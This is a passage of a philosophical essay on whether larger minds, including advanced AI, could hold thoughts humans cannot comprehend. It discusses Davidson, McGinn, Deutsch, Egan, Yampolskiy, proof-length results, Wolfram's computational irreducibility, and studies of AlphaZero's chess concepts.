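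Wolpert also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. It uses the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that if all n cases examined so far have some feature, the chance that the next case has it too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Every other species is unable to understand parts of human science. If there have been a billion of them, then by this rule the chance that humans have no similar deficiency is about one in a billion.

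The rule assumes that humans are like a species picked at random. But no other species writes or proves theorems, and the same calculation would give humans a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to. Humans are already known to be exceptional in the abilities that matter here, although that doesn't show that their abilities are unlimited.

The essay is also hard to apply to machines, because digital computers work with finite strings of symbols from a finite set. A larger mind running on one would have the same restriction. Wolpert still expects humanity's successors, biological or artificial, to conceive of more than we do, and proposes asking them what we have missed.

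### Whether an untranslatable concept makes sense

The philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that anyone could make sense of the idea of a completely alien set of concepts. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he treats a conceptual scheme as a language, or a group of languages that speakers can translate into one another. A completely alien scheme would then be a language that no one could translate into ours. But it is unclear what would show that it was a language. To treat a noise as a statement, a listener has to credit the speaker with beliefs and intentions, and it is hard to see how to credit anyone with detailed beliefs without interpreting their words.

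A chain of translators does not avoid this difficulty. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but no one can translate Plutonian into English. The English speakers know that Plutonian is a language only because the Saturnians seem to say they are translating it. The English speakers would have reason to wonder whether they had understood the Saturnians correctly. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, Davidson concludes that no one could be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts.

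The best reply is that the claim about larger minds doesn't require translation to fail completely. A larger mind might speak good English but use a few terms nobody could translate. If its predictions about physics kept coming true, and were worse when it avoided those terms, people would have good evidence that the terms meant something. They would still find it hard to tell whether the mind had a new concept or an unusual belief about familiar things. Davidson discusses partial failures separately, and the argument about the Plutonians does not rule them out.

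The argument is also about what people could recognise. Nagel holds that reality doesn't depend on what we can recognise, so minds with alien concepts could exist even if we could never identify one.

### Questions that animals cannot ask

Another objection to the comparison with animals is that humans can ask questions they can't yet answer. A chimpanzee is not puzzled by quantum theory, because it can't form the questions that the theory answers. Humans can ask how the brain produces consciousness, or whether a major mathematical conjecture is true. If we have the concepts to state a question precisely, perhaps we can also understand the answer.

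McGinn replies that recognising a problem and solving it are different abilities. Young children can often see that something needs explaining before they can follow the explanation. The Humean mind might likewise notice many puzzling things about the physical world but never understand them, because it couldn't form the concept of an atom.

Wolpert notes that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, lacks even the idea of a question. He suggests that humans may lack something equally basic, and that if so, we wouldn't notice anything was missing.

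Both replies are reasonable, but they make closure very hard to detect. If a mind that is closed to a concept may be either permanently puzzled or not puzzled at all, then whether it is puzzled is not much evidence of closure.

### Theories that work without making sense

Boudry and colleagues distinguish two ways something could be beyond human understanding. People might be unable to produce a true theory of it, or they might have the theory but be unable to grasp it intuitively.

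A tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, illustrates the difference. Moving a cube in a fourth direction and joining each corner to its new position gives a tesseract. A cube has 8 corners and 12 edges, so a tesseract has 16 corners and 32 edges (12 from the cube in each position and 8 joining the corners). Mathematicians can work out many more properties of tesseracts, but probably none of them can picture one as they picture a cube.

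Vlerick and Boudry use this distinction against McGinn in an earlier article, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). People's bewilderment about consciousness suggests at most that they would not find the true theory intuitive. It doesn't show that scientists will never have one. Conversely, people can fully grasp a false theory, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that their argument defeats McGinn's case but doesn't prove that nothing is closed to human minds.

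Quantum mechanics is the main test case in *The end of science?*, because it predicts experiments with great accuracy and is notoriously hard to make sense of. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, and arrives a quarter of the time when only one is open. Quantum mechanics assigns each route a number called an amplitude. To get the probability that the particle arrives, we add the amplitudes of the open routes and square the total. (Amplitudes are generally complex numbers, but ordinary ones are enough here.) An amplitude of either ½ or −½ gives a probability of ¼ for one route alone. With both routes open, two amplitudes of ½ add up to 1, so the particle always arrives, but amplitudes of ½ and −½ add up to 0, so it never does. Opening a second route can therefore stop the particle from arriving, although we might expect it to double the probability.

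Physics students get used to this partly by analogy with waves, where a crest and a trough cancel when they meet. Boudry and colleagues report that experts often know roughly what the result will be before they calculate it, and can sense when an answer is wrong. They also point out that analogies can build on one another. Isaac Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop, and Ernest Rutherford later used the orbits of planets to explain the atom. Physicists have since replaced Rutherford's model, but students still use it as a step towards the modern one.

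Quantum mechanics is a poor example of a closed concept. Comprehension in the sense used here requires being able to say what would change if a part changed, and someone who knows how amplitudes add can say what happens when a route closes or a sign flips. In the same way, someone who knows how to build a tesseract can work out that its five-dimensional counterpart has 80 edges. According to Scientific American's article, by contrast, physicists accepted quantum mechanics because it works, and the theory has made reality less comprehensible. That is reasonable if comprehension requires a picture of what the particle is doing, which physicists still disagree about.

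The distinction between having a theory and understanding it also supports the claim about larger minds, since Boudry and colleagues allow that there may one day be scientific theories that nobody can understand.

### What tools and other people add

Many of the limits that philosophers cite apply to one brain working alone. Boudry and colleagues argue that the lone brain is the wrong test, because people extend their minds with writing, mathematics, instruments and other people. No climate scientist could model the climate unaided, and probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though physicists collectively do.

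In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visited Earth 40,000 years ago. Humans had evolved among medium-sized, slow-moving objects, so the visitors might have predicted that we would never understand curved space-time or quantum theory unless our biology changed. They would have been wrong, because we have come to understand both although our biology has hardly changed.

But the same prediction about chimpanzees would have been right. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only certain calculations, while humans are more like general-purpose computers. Their suggestion resembles Deutsch's argument that human minds are universal, and it depends on whether time and paper can make up for a small memory.

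Wolpert doubts that tools have given people any wholly new mental abilities, rather than just greatly enlarging the ones they had. An ultraviolet camera helps because it turns ultraviolet light into colours people can see. A similar tool for a closed concept would have to turn it into concepts people have or could learn, but if that were possible, the concept would not be closed. It is hard to tell in advance, though, which concepts people could learn, as the alien anthropologists' mistake illustrates.

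Boudry and colleagues also think that any limit to human knowledge will probably be gradual, with progress becoming slower and requiring more resources but never reaching a definite stopping point. Such a limit of degree could still be final in practice. If each advance took twice as much work as the one before, the thirty-first would take about a billion times as much as the first.

Finally, they challenge anyone who calls something a permanent mystery to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people closer to understanding it. No one could do this. The challenge is fair to McGinn, because he could be sure that humans will never grasp the explanation of consciousness only if he knew a good deal about that explanation. But Nagel makes the more modest claim that some concept may be closed to us, which doesn't require such knowledge. Showing that every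 concept is within human reach would be at least as hard as showing that one isn't.

### Whether a tangled thought is closed

A thought with a thousand interdependent parts might contain only familiar concepts, with each step as ordinary as comparing two numbers. If so, the argument about whether some concepts are closed to human minds might be irrelevant to whether humans could comprehend the thought.

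Edward gives an example of a person who can't understand an explanation despite having all the necessary concepts. A child who knows how to play chess watches a player resign because the opponent could force checkmate in four moves. The players explain how and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow. Tests reveal that the child will never follow such explanations except in fairly simple positions. Yet the child knows what a king, a move and checkmate are, and what it means to be able to force checkmate in four moves. Edward concludes that we might be unable to understand a superior being's description of something even if it used only concepts we have.

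The child is imaginary, and Edward stipulates that the failure is permanent. The example therefore shows that the idea makes sense, but not that adult humans are ever in the child's position. It also shows that the claim about larger minds could be true even if no concept is closed to us. The example avoids Davidson's objection because the players' explanation is in the child's own language.

McGinn's definition might cover the child, since it includes understanding a theory as well as grasping a property. But his reasons for believing in closure don't apply. In later work, which Boudry and colleagues summarise, McGinn proposed that humans understand things by breaking them down into elements and finding the laws by which these combine, and that this method fails for consciousness. The method does work for a tangled thought, because such a thought consists of elements and the connections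 between them. On McGinn's account, a tangled thought is the kind of thing people can understand, and the only difficulty is that there is too much of it.

Computer-checked proofs are an even clearer case. In a proof checker such as Lean, every new term must be defined using earlier ones, going back to a few basic notions that people understand. A machine that invents a concept for such a proof therefore has to build it from concepts humans already have. The definition may still be too long for anyone to follow, and people may not see why the machine chose it.

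A larger mind might still treat a whole tangle of related ideas as a single concept and use it as easily as people use the word "prime". A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is not the product of two smaller whole numbers, so even this simple concept relates several things. Dogs can't form it, but it is unclear whether they lack some special ingredient or just can't relate that many things at once. If they just can't relate enough things, this standard example of a limit of kind results from a small working memory. A larger mind's concepts could be out of our reach for the same reason, even if we knew all their parts, though we have the advantage over dogs of being able to write the parts down.

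## Whether time and paper make up for a small memory

Someone who can write down the parts of a thought can store as many as their paper will hold. Deutsch has argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and many interviews since that people with tools like paper can understand anything that has an explanation.

### The argument from universality

Deutsch's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Explaining something is a way of processing information.
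2. Physical objects can process information only by computing, and a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a universal computer, and people are universal explainers, meaning that they can create any explanation that any being could create.
4. A larger mind can therefore differ from a human one only in what it knows, how fast it works and how much it remembers.
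5. People can learn what it knows, and can add speed and memory with writing, computers and eventually implants.
6. People can therefore understand anything that a larger mind can.

The claim about computers is the best-supported part of the argument. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that could do any calculation a clerk could do by following rules with pencil and paper. One such machine can imitate any other by reading a description of it and working out what it would do next. Deutsch told Naval (2024) in *The Deutsch Files II* that aliens might have computers that were faster or had more memory, "but that's it".

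Strictly speaking, a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no physical object has. Deutsch acknowledges this in a conversation with Steven Pinker, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He adds that his own computer behaves exactly like a universal one during their call, because the call doesn't exceed its memory. A brain also behaves like a universal computer when a thought fits into its memory, but the dispute is about thoughts that may not fit.

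The claim that people are universal explainers has less support. Deutsch argues that believing only superhuman minds could explain some part of the world, however much automation we had, would be like believing in the supernatural. This is a good reason not to believe in any particular mystery of this kind without evidence. But a fact that only a larger mind could explain would still have an explanation, so it would not be supernatural.

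### Egan's Amiga

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan also starts from Turing's result. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he says that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, his 1988 Amiga 500 could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time. He suspects that much the same is true of minds. In his view, people have crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any other being capable of abstract reasoning. He thinks billion-year-old aliens would have plenty to tell us, but that we could understand it with enough patience and "a very large notebook".

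How long this takes depends on the program. An Amiga disk holds 880 kilobytes, so about 2,400 disks would match the memory of an iMac with two gigabytes. If a program works through the data on one disk before moving to the next, its user seldom has to swap disks. But a program may also jump unpredictably around its memory, and a computer from 2008 could make about ten million such jumps a second. If every jump needed a different disk and each swap took ten seconds, the Amiga's owner would need about three years to reproduce one second of the iMac's work, even though the disks hold everything the program needs.

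### What separates people from chimpanzees

Deutsch doesn't think brain size is the main thing holding chimpanzees back. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), he said that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge of how to learn language, and that surgery on its nerve cells might put that knowledge there and so make the chimpanzee a person.

If he is right, the universality of computers can't explain why people understand more than chimpanzees, because both have suitable brains. The difference lies in the programs those brains run, and a larger mind might differ from ours in the same way. A reader who commented on Egan's interview gave the example of two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka. They ran on the same hardware, but Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger, enough to score about ten points for every one its opponent scored.

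Deutsch also told Pinker that a universal computer comes with almost nothing built in, and that the real problem is creating the knowledge to program it. A brain might therefore be able to run the program for understanding some thought but have no way to acquire that program, since people can't wipe their brains and load new contents.

Deutsch answers that the ability to explain is all or nothing. In his book he allows that there could be other levels of universality, but he tentatively assumes that the abilities that make someone a person arrive together in one jump. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, because without it a larger mind could have better programs as well as more memory.

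Variation among people makes the assumption harder to accept. Patel, in *David Deutsch*, asks whether everyone could learn quantum computing, given that more than a fifth of Americans in a national survey couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch says they could, apart from people with serious brain damage. He compares those who don't learn it to his colleague Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to learn it. Patel replies that identical twins raised apart have similar IQ scores, which suggests that more than culture or motivation is involved. Neither can point to an experiment in which people who struggle with arithmetic received decades of skilled and patient teaching, so it remains unclear how far such people could get.

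Supporters of Egan and Deutsch have added an argument in online discussions. If we are to larger minds as dogs are to us, then some other animal should be to dogs as dogs are to us. But fish don't find dogs incomprehensible, because fish don't comprehend anything. On this view, comprehension began at a single point, and there is no series of levels to extend upwards. Opponents reply that it would be a strange coincidence if the highest possible kind of intelligence were also just enough for a primate to start farming. The coincidence is less strange if universality made farming possible, but that would only explain why humans have reached this threshold, and there could still be another above it.

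### How much fits into a lifetime

Universality doesn't guarantee that a person has enough time to understand a thought. Deutsch says people could have any conversation, but he conceded to Patel that he doesn't really mean any, because the two of them will probably be dead in a hundred years.

Someone who reads forty 500-word pages an hour for eight hours every day reads about 58 million words a year. In sixty years, that comes to 3.5 billion words, or seven million pages. That is enough to read the 100,000-page concept seventy times, but only if the reader can take the pages in order without going back to earlier ones.

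| What the person reads | Words | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The 100,000 pages, once each | 50 million | 10 months |
| The same, consulting 1,000 other pages for each page | 50 billion | 860 years |
| The same, consulting all the other pages for each page | 5 trillion | 86,000 years |
| A text a million times longer, once through | 50 trillion | 860,000 years |

Interdependence can therefore make a text impossible for a person to understand even when it is short enough to read. Notes wouldn't save much of the rereading, because the concept has no useful summary. The assumed reading speed is also generous. At a page an hour, which is not unusual for difficult mathematics, reading the 100,000 pages once would take 34 years.

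Deutsch answered estimates like these long before the interviews, in *The Theory of Everything* (Deutsch, 1996), the opening chapter of an earlier book. He recalls being told as a child that no one could now learn more than a tiny fraction of what is known. He refused to believe it, because by "known" he meant "understood". No one could memorise every recorded position of the planets, but many astrophysicists understand how planets move, because one theory covers all the observations.

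This is a good answer where such a theory exists. The planets' positions have a short explanation, so nobody needs to read the archives. The answer doesn't help with a thought that has no shorter version, and the universality of computers doesn't guarantee that every thought has one.

### Storage and working memory

Deutsch usually discusses memory as storage. He told Harris that available memory doesn't limit our thinking, since we have a lifetime to fill it. If aliens wanted to tell us something that took up a terabyte and our brains could hold only 100 gigabytes, we could enlarge our brains.

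Psychologists measure a different limit, on how many interacting variables a person can consider at once. The people in Halford's experiment on bar charts had plenty of unused storage, but they still did no better than chance when five variables interacted. Harald Striepe, another reader of *Interview with Greg Egan*, objected on these grounds, arguing that conscious understanding requires some simultaneous modelling, which a single stream of simple steps doesn't provide.

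Paper helps with working memory, up to a point. A stroke survivor in one of the online discussions had lost much of their working memory and could manage simple problems, but lost track when a problem had a second level of indirection. About two weeks into recovery, this person reinvented the list and felt "indescribably smarter". The list preserved the items, but the person still had to bring them back to mind a few at a time to relate them to one another. Working this way is enough for a thought in which each result is simpler than the items it came from.

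### Running a thought without understanding it

Suppose someone with unlimited time simulates another person's brain on paper. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. If simulating one second of brain activity takes one calculation per connection, and the person does one calculation a second, reproducing that second takes about three million years.

Even with that much time, the person with the pencil might never find out what the thought was about. The pages would look much the same whether the simulated brain was working out a proof or remembering a joke in Mandarin. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining someone who doesn't know Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. That person doesn't understand Chinese, even if the person and the paper together count as understanding it.

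Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Albert Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." But Einstein wrote down intermediate results and took the important ones back into his head in a form he could reason with, whereas a person carrying out the simulation takes back only the next number to calculate.

The person could still find out what would happen if part of the thought changed, by altering one number and spending another three million years on the calculation, but would not learn why the result was different. *The Theory of Everything* contains a good argument that this falls short of understanding. Deutsch imagines that an alien gives us an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. If we described a spaceship to it, the oracle could tell us that the ship would explode on take-off, but not how to prevent this. For that, we would have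 to understand how the ship was supposed to work. The brain on paper likewise predicts one person's thoughts without explaining them.

A person can also understand a process without carrying it out. The Ackermann function, a standard example in computer science, takes two whole numbers and follows three short rules, whose only arithmetic is adding or subtracting one. Its value for 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, so nobody could reach it by applying the rules one step at a time. But a student can work out that each row of the function's table repeats the operation of the row before, so repeated adding becomes multiplying, and repeated multiplying becomes taking powers. The student can then write the value as 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3.

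So Turing's result alone does not establish Deutsch's conclusion. Some of Egan's defenders argue that anyone who can get from one equation to the next can follow a proof of any length, even if they can hold only a few equations in mind at once. This is true given enough time and paper, so people can verify any finite proof. To show that they can also comprehend it, Deutsch has to rely on the claim that people are universal explainers.

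### Limits that no one can lift

Several critics find it misleading to say that people could understand something "in principle" if it would take them longer than the age of the universe. Pinker raised a related objection with Deutsch about machines, arguing that we can say a universal computer could hold a conversation, drive a car and change a diaper only if we ignore how much time and computing power this might take.

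Some of these limits apply to larger minds too. Deutsch's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. He says we couldn't solve many cases of it in the age of the universe. A larger mind could solve more of them, but it would also reach cases too large for it to solve. When Patel asked whether a finite amount of matter would put an end to progress, Deutsch guessed that there was no such limit. If there were one, he said, it would come from the universe rather than from any inherent limit of our hardware, and we could still choose which ideas to fill the available space with.

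The limits that matter to the claim are those a larger mind can get past and people can't. A limit of degree can have the same effect as a limit of kind. An engineer who has a week to decide whether to trust a machine's design can't understand it in time, whether understanding it would take 860,000 years or is impossible.

The difference matters to someone with time to improve the explanation. A text that takes 860,000 years to read would take about ten months if researchers found ways to halve its length twenty times. No amount of shortening would help with a concept that people can't form. A limit of degree might therefore be worth working on, even when nobody alive could get past it.

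### Yampolskiy's demand for complete accuracy

Yampolskiy reaches the opposite conclusion from Deutsch. He argues that advanced AI will make some decisions that are unexplainable and some that are incomprehensible. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both "100% accurate" and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it.

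The definitions treat an incomplete explanation as inaccurate. In the mortgage example, naming two of the hundred facts counts as inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. But suppose the system adds up points and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant's income and missed payments bring the score to 20, and the other 98 facts could add 15 at most. The applicant can then correctly say that those two facts guaranteed the rejection, and that improving the others wouldn't have changed it. If the other facts could have added 60 points, the same explanation would be misleading.

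Neural networks do more than add up points. The effect of one fact may depend on many others, so misleading cases could be common. Yampolskiy's standard doesn't distinguish misleading cases from harmless ones. For example, it implies that nobody understands why water boils, because nobody can list what every molecule is doing.

He makes a similar assumption when he argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind that has many more. But people don't need a separate mental state for every state of the thing they understand. A child can understand a row of 300 light switches, even though it has more possible settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

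His argument from classes of automata is more interesting. Computer scientists rank idealised machines by their memory. A finite automaton's only memory is a fixed number of internal states. A pushdown automaton also has a stack, which works like an unlimited pile of notes, but it can read only the top one. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape and can go back to any part of it. Each type can recognise patterns that types with more limited memory can't.

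Nested brackets show the difference. In a string of round and square brackets, each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of ten opening brackets. A finite automaton with 1,000 states must reach the same state after at least two of them, so it can't accept the correct closing brackets for both while rejecting the wrong ones. A pushdown automaton puts each opening bracket on its stack and removes it when the matching one arrives, which works at any depth.

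Yampolskiy thinks people will compare to superintelligent systems roughly as weaker automata compare to stronger ones. A machine that could hold a trillion items in short-term memory, where people hold about seven, would seem to us to have infinite memory. He concedes that people and such machines belong to the same class in theory, "given infinite time", but says that they don't in practice.

This concession weakens the argument a good deal. The theorems compare fixed memory with unlimited memory, and a trillion items is still a fixed amount, so a real superintelligent machine would also be a finite automaton. A person with a pencil and an unlimited supply of paper has the abilities of a Turing machine. Someone who can remember the order of only seven brackets can check a million of them by crossing off matching pairs. The argument is therefore about unaided people with limited time. It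 is plausible for them, but the figures for memory and reading speed already support that conclusion without automata theory.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's proof that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in a given formal system. If decisions correspond to such statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. He acknowledges that this correspondence may not preserve what the decisions are about. A larger mind using the same formal system couldn't prove the unprovable statements either. Deutsch discussed a similar case with Patel. If the laws of physics contained a function whose values no one could compute, physicists would write it as f(x) and study its properties. They would lose some predictions but could still understand the laws.

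### When added memory becomes part of the mind

The appeal to implants is the hardest part of Deutsch's argument to assess. He told Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily. Deutsch says only that expanding a brain breaks no law of physics, which is probably true, but no existing implant greatly increases the number of things a person can relate to each other at once.

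Suppose something raised the number of items a woman could hold in mind at once from four to forty over twenty years. She would remember her earlier life and care about the same people, and there would be no particular day on which she became someone else. If she then grasped how the parts of an enormous thought fit together, it would be natural to say she comprehended it.

She couldn't go back and explain it to her earlier self, though. A physicist would have the same trouble explaining to a five-year-old why the mathematics of symmetry matters to semiconductors. The child might learn to move the symbols around correctly, but would have no idea why. The physicist was once five and grew into someone who understands semiconductor physics, but that doesn't mean five-year-olds can understand it.

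The woman has likewise comprehended the thought by becoming a larger mind. Whether she is still human depends partly on what we choose to call human, but either way her neighbours without implants have the same limits as before. Harris described Deutsch's claim as one about "human beings as we currently are", and the woman's success is no evidence for that version.

The implant changes how many items a person can relate to one another, which is the limit in dispute. Other aids leave the person's mind as it was. A notebook brings items back for its owner to relate, and a computer verifies that a conclusion follows.

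### What each side would have to concede

Someone who agrees with Deutsch and Egan has to accept that an ordinary person with a notebook and sixty years to read could fail to comprehend some thoughts. They also have to decide whether comprehension with the help of implants counts as human comprehension. If it does, Deutsch's conclusion is plausible, but it is about what people could become. If it doesn't, he needs a reason to think that every thought can be explained to a mind that can relate only about four things at once, and the universality of computers isn't such a reason.

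A small memory doesn't by itself prove that a larger mind's thoughts would be impossible for humans to comprehend. It makes people slow, and some causes of that slowness can be removed. Even a thought that would now take 860,000 years to read may have a short restatement that nobody has found.

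## Whether a better concept can always shrink a tangled thought

In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell set out the laws of electricity and magnetism in twenty equations. Two decades later Oliver Heaviside reduced them to four, partly by treating the three components of a field as one object, a vector, and naming a few operations on vectors. Students now learn the four equations in a single course, and anyone who needs the components can still write them out.

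Optimists about human understanding expect that, in general, a better concept can shrink a tangled thought. People can relate only about four items at once, but each item can contain a great deal. If a thought has too many parts, someone can invent a concept that combines several of them into one, and repeat this until there are few enough to relate at once. The chunking experiments support the idea that people can combine items this way. But the argument also assumes that a suitable concept always exists, which is doubtful.

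### How much a lemma can save

A lemma is a result that a mathematician proves once and then uses repeatedly. Suppose we know only that 0 has some property and that whenever a number has it, the next number does too. Proving that 1,024 has the property, one number at a time, takes 1,024 steps. But we can prove in two steps a lemma that whenever a number x has the property, x + 2 does too. Using that lemma twice proves the same for x + 4, using the new one twice proves it for x + 8, and so on. The tenth lemma covers x + 1,024. Proving all ten takes 20 steps, and applying the last one to 0 takes one more, so the whole proof takes 21.

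A new concept can save far more. We can call x a booster if adding 2ˣ to any number with the property gives another number with the property. Zero is a booster, because 2⁰ is 1. If x is a booster, so is x + 1, because adding 2ˣ⁺¹ is the same as adding 2ˣ twice. Being a booster is therefore another property that 0 has and that passes from each number to the next, so we can define a second-level booster in the same way, as a number x such that adding 2ˣ to any booster gives another booster. Defining each further level and repeating the argument for it takes the same few lines.

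Zero is a booster at every level. Because it is a sixth-level booster, 1 is a fifth-level booster, which makes 2 a fourth-level booster, 4 a third-level one, 16 a second-level one and 65,536 an ordinary booster. So 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ has the original property, and a proof without lemmas would have to go through every whole number below it.

In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that lemmas are never necessary in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "not" and "if". In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems whose proofs with lemmas grow slowly, while their shortest proofs without lemmas grow as towers of powers of two, like the numbers in the booster example.

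The philosopher George Boolos gave an even more extreme case in *A Curious Inference* (1987). His example uses a relative of the Ackermann function, f, for which f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, and so on. The premises are that f obeys its defining rules, that 1 has some property, and that whenever a number has the property, so does the next. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property. Most people who understand the definitions see at once that the conclusion follows, because f(5, 5) is a whole number, however large.

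Boolos showed that any proof of this in first-order logic has more symbols than the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody could write it out even with a symbol on every atom in the universe, and lemmas don't shorten it enough to matter. In second-order logic, which also allows statements about all collections of things, the proof takes about a page. It defines a whole number as something that belongs to every collection containing 1 and the successor of each of its members. It then shows that f of two whole numbers is always a whole number, without working out any values. Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues reported in 2023 that automated provers could find such a short proof once people had supplied suitable shorthand definitions.

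These results are the best evidence for the optimists because they show that a one-page proof can replace one too long to fit in the universe. But the long proofs can be shortened this much because they apply the same few rules over and over. A thought with a thousand parts that all depend on one another in different ways has much less repetition for a new concept to remove.

### Theorems whose proofs stay long

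Logic also shows that no fixed stock of concepts can shorten every proof. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. Suppose we could calculate, from a statement's length, a limit within which it must have a proof if it has one at all. A program could then check every text up to that limit and decide whether a proof exists, which Church and Turing ruled out. So for any limit we can calculate this way, even a tower of twos as high as the statement is long, some theorems have no proof that short, however cleverly people choose their lemmas.

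An optimist can reply that people may change the system, as Boolos did. Kurt Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a statement that shows how much this can help. In effect, it reads: "This statement has no proof in this system shorter than a million pages." If it did have a shorter proof, anyone could refute it by pointing to that proof, and the system would contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, the statement is true. It can also be proved inside the system by checking every shorter text, but that proof is at least a million pages long. Someone who assumes the system is consistent needs only the few sentences above.

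A theorem that needs a million pages in one system may therefore need only a paragraph in another. But every new system of this kind also has short theorems with enormous proofs. People might not find the system that shortens a particular thought, or might not be able to learn it if they did.

A simpler argument against the optimists rests on counting descriptions. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a description. Most strings therefore have a Kolmogorov complexity close to their own length. This limit applies to every language, including future ones with better concepts, because a new word that shortens one text uses up a short description that another text could have had.

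The usual reply is that useful thoughts are not typical strings, because a mind reaches its conclusions by reasoning from what it knows rather than at random. If the mind is a computer program, then the program, the question and the starting data together completely describe its thought. This description may be far shorter than the thought written out in full.

The reply is sound, but it helps the optimists less than they need, because a short description of a process may not provide a short way to understand its outcome.

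### Irreducible processes and pockets of order

Two rules for colouring a row of cells show the difference between a process with a shortcut and one that Stephen Wolfram would call computationally irreducible. Both start from a single black cell and recolour all the cells simultaneously.

Under one rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Two steps of this rule have the same effect as one step that uses the cells two places away on each side. Four steps match one step that uses the cells four places away, and the pattern continues with each doubling. If the row starts with a single black cell, then after 1,024 steps exactly two cells are black, each 1,024 places from the original one, and a person can work this out without filling in the million or so cells in between.

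Under the other rule, which Wolfram calls rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour's colour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white, and takes the opposite colour otherwise. This rule is hardly more complicated, but the middle column of cells looks random. Wolfram has long used rule 30 as an example of a process with no shortcut.

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram applies this idea to minds larger than ours. He argues that brains cope with an irreducible world because every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", regularities that let a mind predict an outcome without working through every step. Each useful concept captures one of these pockets. Human languages have around 30,000 common words, and Wolfram suggests that a bigger brain might handle millions. Artificial neural networks already have millions of internal clusters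 that look like concepts, most of which have no human word.

Technical jargon gives some idea of the effects of a larger vocabulary. Specialists can say in one word what others need a nested phrase to express, but they spend longer learning the vocabulary and find it harder to say something slightly different. Wolfram also expects a bigger brain to have a larger working memory, which would allow more deeply nested phrases. A mind that knew many fields could find analogies between them that no human knows enough fields to notice.

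Wolfram does not expect a bigger brain to escape irreducibility. His example is combinators, a way of expressing any computation using only a few abstract operations. Most people find them almost impossible to understand, and he suspects that nothing that works like a brain could understand them, whatever its size. He is more hopeful about ordinary abstraction. In his experience, people need months or years to get used to one level before they can move to the next, but most higher levels then feel no different in structure from the lower ones.

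On this view, a larger mind could probably roughly explain its thoughts to people. But it might still use abstractions that people can't perceive, just as a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy recognises only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

The essay relies on analogies and on Wolfram's experience of designing a programming language, and gives no way to estimate how many pockets of reducibility only a bigger brain could use. Even infinitely many pockets might not include one that answers a particular question. In the rule 30 pattern, for instance, the outermost cell on each side is always black, so its colour can be predicted without running the rule, but this doesn't help predict the colour of the middle cell.

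Wolfram's account makes the claim about larger minds more precise. If no shortcut exists, a larger mind has to run all the steps too. It gets the answer sooner than people do but doesn't understand any better why the answer is what it is. For a larger mind to comprehend something that people can't, it must have found a shortcut whose concepts people can't learn.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

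We can test this with board games, because programs play them far better than people and anyone can check whether people learn from the programs. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, as they report in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*.

The overlap may not be complete. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50% to 65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may just be selecting a move, which no longer requires a description of the position.

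Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lists along AlphaZero's preferred line of play with those along lines it rejected. They then looked for candidate concepts, each a small set of weights on these numbers that gave the preferred line a higher score at every move.

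Schut and colleagues kept a candidate concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero didn't already know it and could learn it from examples. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts didn't distinguish AlphaZero's games well enough from human players' games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

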